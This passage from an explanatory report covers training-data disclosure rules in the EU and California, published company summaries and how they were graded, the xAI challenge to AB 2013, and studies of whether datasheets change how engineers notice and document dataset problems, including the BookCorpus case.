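- whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
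- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- the collection period, and whether collection is continuing
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Several of these require only a yes-or-no answer, so a developer can say that its data includes personal information without saying whose or what kind.

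California's AB 2013 doesn't make clear how far a developer can merge its datasets into one description. According to an article from the law firm ECJ, legislators replaced a required "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary", partly because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be a trade secret. But the article says a single summary of everything would arguably defeat the law's purpose, since readers couldn't tell who had supplied which dataset. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

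### Which datasheet questions became law?

The table compares the three legal forms with the datasheet. The high-risk column combines Article 10 with Annex IV.

| | Datasheet | EU high-risk file | EU public summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | How the creators obtained the data | Provenance and selection | Large public datasets and top domains by name, others in general terms | Sources or owners |
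| Collection period | Required answer | Not listed | Crawling period and latest collection date | Period and date of first use |
| Personal data | Identifiability, notice and consent | Original purpose of collection | Whether the company used its users' data | Whether there is any |
| Labelling | Process, workers and pay | Procedures | Not listed | Types of labels |
| Demographics | Subgroups in the data | Data must represent the people the system is for | Languages, plus an open field for other characteristics | Not listed |
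| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses of the dataset | Purpose of the system | Not listed | How the data serves the system's purpose |
| Maintenance | Contact, corrections and old versions | Changes to the system | New version after further training | New version after a substantial change |

All three require some account of the sources. None specifically requires annotators' demographics or pay, a statement of whether people consented, or a list of uses the dataset doesn't suit. A company could therefore comply fully and still leave out most of what Bender and Friedman wanted to know about speakers and annotators.

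The high-risk file partly makes up for this with test results. Annex IV requires the file to report the system's accuracy for specific groups of people the system is meant for. If software that ranks applicants makes more mistakes with older people, those figures show the problem directly, whereas a breakdown of the training data by age only suggests checking for it.

The EU's public summary is meant for different readers. The Commission designed it mainly to help people exercise their legal rights, and gives copyright holders as its first example. That is why the summary includes domain names but nothing specific about labelling.

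### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form, so a reader can't tell whether the model was trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

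The summary names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A newspaper publisher can't tell from these whether its site is included. On the question of whether it has licensed data from copyright holders, OpenAI ticks "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and explains that its partnerships may include access to archives that aren't public.

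Some answers are more specific. OpenAI says it trained the model on data from users of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the synthetic data. It also names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know which one to block. It says "experienced professionals" helped create examples of office work, but not how many there were, where they lived or what they earned. The form has no specific field for these details.

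OpenAI's summary gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company didn't exist until December 2015. The earliest pages must have come from someone else's crawler, yet the summary names only GPTBot. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California summary says the company began collecting data around 2018. Both start dates could be right if 2013 is when someone saved the earliest pages and 2018 is when OpenAI began acquiring them, but readers can't tell from either summary.

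### How good are the published summaries?

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a file about Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as the legal summary. They assessed all five against 242 criteria, giving more weight to the important ones. The criteria measured transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people could find and understand it).

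The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 file scored 33% and 25%. In response to a question about whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

These scores are only a rough guide. One researcher assigned them and another checked them, so there were no independent scores to compare. Neither could see the training data, so they couldn't confirm the answers. They also left out questions that didn't apply, so Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, could score well while disclosing relatively little.

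The overall scores also don't match the stated method. Blankvoort and colleagues say they averaged the scores for each section. For usefulness, this would give about 70% for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and 83% for Bielik, a model from the SpeakLeash project. The paper reports 86% for SmolLM3 and 71% for Bielik, which reverses their order.

Two of the researchers work with the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the search. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026) and 80 by early December (*GPAI Training Transparency*). Some of the increase comes from newly released models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered. OpenAI and Google released major models in 2025 with only brief descriptions of the data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The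 first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

By the lab's preliminary count, another 46 models should have a summary but don't, including four of IBM's Granite models. IBM was more open about its data than any other company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a missing summary doesn't always mean a company is secretive.

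The lab had graded 64 summaries by December. Seven received an A+ for usefulness, all from four smaller developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness and a C or C+ for transparency.

In August, the lab found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Google covered whole families of models in one document, and OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, away from its model documentation. Companies also wrote that they "may" take a step to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether they took it for the model in question.

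The lab campaigns for fuller disclosure, and its scoring treats optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The missing domain names are stronger evidence of a breach, because anyone can compare the answer with the template.

### Trade secrets and the level of detail

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. In a later brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

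On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law temporarily. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the court considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech because they help the public choose between models. US courts protect commercial speech less strongly. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law stays in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law while the case continues, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

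California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This is a good answer given how companies now apply the law, since neither OpenAI nor xAI has posted much more than broad groups of sources, but it would be weaker if the state later demanded more. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

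Copyright holders complain that the rules require too little. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the EU template after repeated calls for more detail. In a copyright case, authors must prove that the company used their work, and a category such as "region-specific portals" won't help them prove it. The Law Society of Ireland points out that disclosures could also expose companies to legal claims in other countries, which gives them a reason for secrecy besides competition.

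In a brief supporting California, AI researchers and two policy groups argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. But neither public summary is detailed enough to reveal most contamination, because a description like "text from Common Crawl" doesn't show whether a particular test was in the data.

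As a compromise, the Commission requires more detail about some sources than others. Companies have the strongest case for keeping the exact mixture of data secret, since it may have taken years of expensive experiments to find. They have a much weaker case for withholding facts such as annotators' native languages or how they obtained consent, which would be of little use to a rival. Lawmakers could require companies to disclose these facts without settling the argument over sources.

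Companies could also give regulators details that they don't publish. Article 53 already lets the AI Office request a general-purpose model's technical file and protects any trade secrets in it. But the AI Office won't check whether a company used a particular work, so a novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books can't find out that way either.

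## Does a datasheet change what its readers and writers do?

A datasheet may lead its readers to raise problems sooner, and writing one carefully can uncover errors that users have missed for years. The evidence for both is limited. The main experiment on readers had 23 participants, and a close study of writers had 14, all from one company. Neither study followed a dataset through to a finished system, so they can't show whether datasheets lead to better models or less harm.

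### A face-recognition task with hidden flaws

In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The figures below come from the dissertation; a journal article on the experiment followed in 2021. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning. They had 3.5 years of experience on average, and eight were students.

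Each participant received a task with several deliberate flaws. In the task, a national chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd supplied 171 photographs of faces as training data and described them as a random sample from a larger set, but had picked them so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Software trained on such photographs would probably make more mistakes on women and people with darker skin, and a mistake could mean accusing an innocent shopper of theft.

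Boyd gave all 23 participants the task and the photographs, and gave 11 of them, chosen at random, a datasheet as well. Everyone spent about 25 minutes deciding whether and how to use the data, thinking aloud while Boyd recorded their speech and screens. In an interview afterward, Boyd began with neutral questions about each person's plan and ended by asking directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

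| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| While working on the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 participants read at least part of the datasheet. Three of them exclaimed at its length when they opened it and moved on, but returned to it when they had questions about the data. The one participant who ignored it was also the only one who never raised an issue. Of the seven who raised an issue while working, four were reading the datasheet at the time, two were reading the task description and one was looking at the photographs.

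By the end of the interview, 10 of the 11 people with a datasheet and all 12 without one had raised an issue. The datasheet may therefore have led people to raise concerns sooner without increasing the number who had them. That could still matter at work, where there is usually no interviewer. Seven people, five of them without a datasheet, raised an issue only when asked directly, and might otherwise have said nothing until the system was in the shops.

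### How much can 23 people show?

The difference between 7 in 11 (64%) and 4 in 12 (33%) is large, but the groups were so small that it could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.22. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance. If the datasheet made no difference, the 11 participants who raised an issue while working would have done so in either group. Random assignment would then put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time, and adding the results at least as unlikely in the other direction brings the total to 22%.

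The result also depends heavily on how one or two people behaved. If one more person with a datasheet had spoken up and one fewer without, the p-value would have been 0.04. With the opposite changes, it would have been 0.68. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points fewer people speaking up to 59 points more, so the experiment is compatible with both no effect and a large one. A study would need more than 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points.

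Boyd concluded that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues "earlier and more frequently", which is a stronger claim than these counts support. "Earlier" can only mean during the task rather than in the interview, because it was sometimes unclear exactly when someone noticed a problem. Boyd could also see from the screens who had a datasheet while labelling the recordings, so unconscious bias could have affected the labels.

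The timing may also have affected the results. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news. Bias in face recognition was already one of the best-known problems in machine learning. If the flaw had been less well known, fewer of the people without a datasheet would probably have spoken up about it, so the datasheet's effect might have been larger.

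### The problems were already on the page

Boyd wrote the datasheet, mostly from facts that the photographs' original curators had published. It included two of the planted problems: the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. The experiment therefore tested what happens when someone has already found and recorded the main problems. Ordinary documentation is seldom this helpful and rarely mentions uses to avoid.

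Some participants did more than repeat what they had read, though. Two first raised the lack of consent, which was in the text, but two others began to worry about bias while reading how the curators had selected the photographs. One of these two reasoned that the dataset would have the same mix of people as the website it came from. This fits Bender and Friedman's view that plain facts about a dataset can help readers foresee its effects.

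Another participant joked through much of the datasheet, asking "do I care?" about one question after another. But on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's possible impact on the people in it, the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". This suggests that a "no" can be useful to readers even when it looks unhelpful, provided the dataset's creator is willing to write it.

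A datasheet can also reassure people too much. One participant took its existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". This person still read it critically and spent longer than anyone else thinking through the ethical issues, but a reader in a hurry might not have looked further. Boyd's experiment couldn't measure this risk, because everyone in the datasheet group had the same detailed, candid document. Comparing it with a vague or misleading one would show whether readers can tell the difference.

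The interviews suggest that asking engineers directly is an easier way to bring out concerns. Boyd proposed asking at irregular intervals, since a question on a regular form could soon get an automatic "no". But asking doesn't give people facts about the data. One participant without a datasheet brought up bias in face recognition within 90 seconds of starting, then opened the photographs and judged them "almost uniformly distributed".

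### From noticing to acting

Four participants considered replacing the flawed dataset with another, and all four had the datasheet. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.04, which looks stronger than the main result, but Boyd recorded many plans, and with so many comparisons one of them is quite likely to differ by chance. One participant without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether, which is at least as drastic as replacing the dataset. Including that person makes the count four with the datasheet and one without, and raises the p-value to 0.15.

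These were also only ideas, some of which people mentioned in response to interview questions. Nobody had to persuade a manager to pay for new data. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) noted that people in both of Boyd's groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans.

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed forms of AI documentation and 22 empirical studies, and found only limited evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes. About half of the empirical studies took place in laboratory settings. The others observed or interviewed people at work, or examined published documents. The review wasn't exhaustive, because they looked for the most relevant work instead of collecting everything that met fixed criteria.

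They also found that readers don't always understand documentation. In one of the studies, people without technical backgrounds used it to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion couldn't identify the model's basic purpose. Boyd's participants all had some training in machine learning, so they were better prepared to understand what they read.

### Fourteen practitioners fill in the questions

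A datasheet can help readers only if its writers produce something useful. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people who would have to write datasheets, including data scientists and software engineers, at a large international technology company in the summer of 2020. The researchers then sent the participants the datasheet's questions in a 15-page Word document, asked them to answer for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again. Two of the five researchers had also helped to write the original datasheet, but the study's findings about it were unfavourable.

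Participants generally thought documentation was useful. They had seen knowledge disappear when colleagues left, and one described a valuable dataset as "useless just because there was no documentation on it". They expected datasheets to help new staff, make existing datasets easier to find, and save participants from repeatedly answering the same questions. One hoped engineers with a datasheet would be less afraid of accidentally breaking a rule.

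But the participants did not connect the questions with harm until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. They cared mainly about whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and much less about whether using it was a good idea. When asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, five participants answered with some version of "no", and others mentioned only uses that policies or regulations already prohibited. On future uses, one participant objected that they "cannot predict the future".

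Participants also had trouble writing for outsiders. Many left terms and tools unexplained, and most answered the first part of a question but skipped the request for details. One gave the dataset's purpose as training a particular model, which would mean nothing to anyone who didn't know the model. When participants didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague for help. Only one of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed had consistently detailed answers.

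Some gaps weren't the writers' fault. People who trained models often didn't know how the data had been collected, while the engineers who collected it didn't know how others would clean or label it. A complete datasheet would have needed answers from both. The datasheet was also designed for fixed datasets, which the researchers had wanted, but ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that grew continuously. One didn't know what to put for the collection period because the company had been gathering the data since its founding.

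### Seven requirements for a better form

From these difficulties, Heger and colleagues derived seven requirements for future forms. The designers should:

- explain how the questions relate to possible harms, and what creators can do about them
- make the form practical, so that the benefits justify the effort
- adapt the questions to the dataset and hide those that don't apply
- automate simple facts but leave responsibility with people
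- make clear that the readers will include people who don't know the dataset
- standardise the documentation and keep it in a central place
- build the form into the tools that creators already use

The first of these addresses the most worrying finding. For example, a creator who reports that a dataset identifies people's race or gender could immediately get advice on testing whether a model works equally well for each group. The fourth goes against participants' wish for as much automation as possible. Heger and colleagues resisted this because, like the datasheet's designers, they wanted people to think about their answers.

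The researchers didn't build and test a form that met the seven requirements, so the requirements remain informed suggestions. They also warned that their study "should not be viewed as an evaluation" of datasheets. Gebru and colleagues intended organisations to adapt the questions and creators to answer them at different stages of a project. The participants in this study instead received the full list at once, outside their normal work, and may well have put in less effort than they would for a real release. But many real creators also have little time and nobody checking their answers.

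The interviews also cast some doubt on Boyd's result for readership. One participant said that most colleagues "glance at the wiki page" and then set up a meeting to ask about the data. Boyd's engineers had 25 minutes, very little else to read and nobody to ask, so it is less surprising that 10 of the 11 read the datasheet.

### Does writing make people think?

The interviews give some evidence that writing a datasheet makes creators reflect, as Gebru and colleagues hoped. One participant found the questions "thought provoking" and began applying them to other datasets. But the study used datasets that already existed, so it couldn't test the more important claim that reading the questions early changes what creators collect.

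Miceli and colleagues instead put reflection first, calling shared reflection on the social and intellectual influences behind a dataset a "necessary precondition for documentation". Heger's results fit this view quite well, because people who had never considered how a dataset might cause harm could answer about 50 questions without starting to consider it. A form can remind people of something they already know how to think about, but it is a poor substitute for training. Reflection may not change much if the person doing it has no say. The founder in Sofia doubted a client's racial categories, but the founder's firm used them anyway.

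A form can give more help than the plain list that Heger's participants received. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to document a model in the same program they use to develop it, with particular attention to ethics. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those with the tool considered ethical concerns and the model's context more deliberately. The study was about model cards, but the approach would suit datasets just as well. The study shows that prompts can affect what people consider as they write, but it does not show that people then build something different.

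Writing documentation as a group may also help. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which Shen and colleagues worked with Wikipedia communities and treated documentation as a way for people with different values to discuss an AI system's design. The study found that this led to better-informed decisions. The discussion may have mattered more than the document, and a team could have that discussion without writing a datasheet.

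### What a datasheet uncovered in BookCorpus

The benefit of writing a datasheet is clearest in the case of BookCorpus, where the datasheet's writers examined the data closely. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the dataset from self-published books they downloaded from the website Smashwords. Developers used it to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and some of OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers had described the dataset in one short paragraph and six summary statistics.

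*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provides a datasheet for BookCorpus, written about six years after the dataset's release. The table compares the original description with what Bandy and Vincent found.

| Subject | Creators' description | Bandy and Vincent's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 11,038 books | 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once |
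| Length | Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 files shorter than that, and 98 empty files |
| Genre | 16 genres, with a few counts | 26.1% romance, compared with 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021 |
| Copyright | Free books | Many notices forbidding redistribution, including one sentence that occurred 111 times |
| Consent | Not mentioned | None from the books' authors |

Six of the books appeared five times each. The creators had stored the books in folders by genre, so a book listed under both romance and fantasy was counted twice. The duplicates probably did little harm in the creators' own project, which matched books with films. They are a bigger concern for a language model, which learns more from text repeated in its training data. The copyright notices could matter to anyone who redistributes the collection, and some authors had since begun charging for books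 that were free when the creators took them.

The datasheet's questions led to several of these discoveries. Bandy and Vincent counted and compared the files to answer how many examples the dataset contained and whether it had errors or redundancies. But creators in a hurry could have just answered "11,038" and "no", as some of Heger's participants might have. Bandy and Vincent compared genres to answer a question they had added themselves. The discoveries were therefore due at least as much to the two researchers' care as to the datasheet.

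Even this datasheet contains mistakes. It reports that 406 of the books now cost money in one place, and 438 in another. It also estimates that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, but the calculation has a typo, 7,815 instead of 7,185, and the correct result is about 3,210. These errors don't affect the main findings. Readers can catch the second one because the datasheet prints the calculation in full, which is good practice for any datasheet.

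Developers had already trained models on the dataset when the datasheet appeared. Bandy and Vincent advised future users to remove duplicates and take care over copyright, but they didn't retrain a model on a corrected version, so the effect of the errors on the existing models is unknown. The case shows that a datasheet can correct the public description of a dataset after release, though a similar check before release could have corrected the data itself.

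### How long does it take?

Most of Heger's participants took between 30 minutes and three hours to fill in the questions. The participant who wrote the only consistently detailed datasheet took five or six hours, but spent only one or two of them on the answers. The rest of the time was spent noting where the company already kept the information, a step the researchers had also requested. At Google, one team spent about 20 hours on a Data Card.

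These figures depend heavily on how much the writers check. Someone who knows a dataset well can write short answers from memory in under an hour. Bandy and Vincent compared thousands of files and collected details of 411,826 books from Smashwords, which must have taken far longer. A time limit of two or three hours would allow a careful description of a familiar dataset, but not the kind of work that uncovered the duplicates.

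Neither Boyd nor Heger and colleagues measured how much time datasheets save readers. If a datasheet takes three hours to write and saves each user 15 minutes of searching or asking, 12 users are enough to recover the writing time. A popular public dataset would reach that number almost at once, but a datasheet for an internal dataset with two users might never save as much time as it took to write unless it prevented a serious mistake.

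Even when documentation saves time overall, the people who write it are often not the ones who benefit. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners tend to see documentation as less relevant to promotion than work on products. One of Heger's participants said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Writers under pressure may copy old text or leave out whatever they don't need themselves, and a reader who relies on the result can end up worse off than one who had to ask.

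### What happens to the finished system?

A datasheet can prevent harm only if somebody reads it, recognises a problem, has the authority to act, and finds a better dataset or a remedy that works. Boyd's experiment covers the first two steps and touches on the last. None of these studies measured which datasets people went on to use, how accurate their models were, whether readers' trust matched the quality of the data, or whether fewer people came to harm. The link between dataset cards and downloads doesn't show that cards affect any of these outcomes, because popular datasets may attract better documentation. The research on mandates covers only what authors report.

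*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, a 2025 study, treats datasheets and model cards as a source of requirements, the written list of what a piece of software must do. A datasheet could then affect the finished system. For example, an engineer who read that a dataset contained few older speakers could add a requirement that the system pass a test on older speakers, and someone would have to check this before the project could finish. The study also cites earlier findings that such documents are often inconsistent and incomplete, so engineers would sometimes have little to work from.

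Researchers could test how datasheets affect dataset choice and accuracy without waiting for a product to go on sale. They could ask several dozen teams to build a speech recogniser for older people and let each team choose from several collections of recordings, one of which contained hardly anyone over 60. Some teams would get careful datasheets, some would get datasheets written in an hour, and some would get none. The researchers would record each team's choice and test all the recognisers on the same older speakers.

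Another useful group would be teams given no datasheet but a small set of recordings of older people to test on. If they did as well as the teams with careful datasheets, dataset creators might do better to use some of the time they spend writing datasheets on test data instead.

Harm is harder to study in an experiment, because serious failures are rare and may appear only after years of use. Investigators could instead start from known failures and check whether the data caused each one, whether the dataset's documentation mentioned the problem, and whether the developers had read that documentation. Longer forms wouldn't help if most developers had never opened the documentation, but better answers might help if they had read it and found nothing about the problem.
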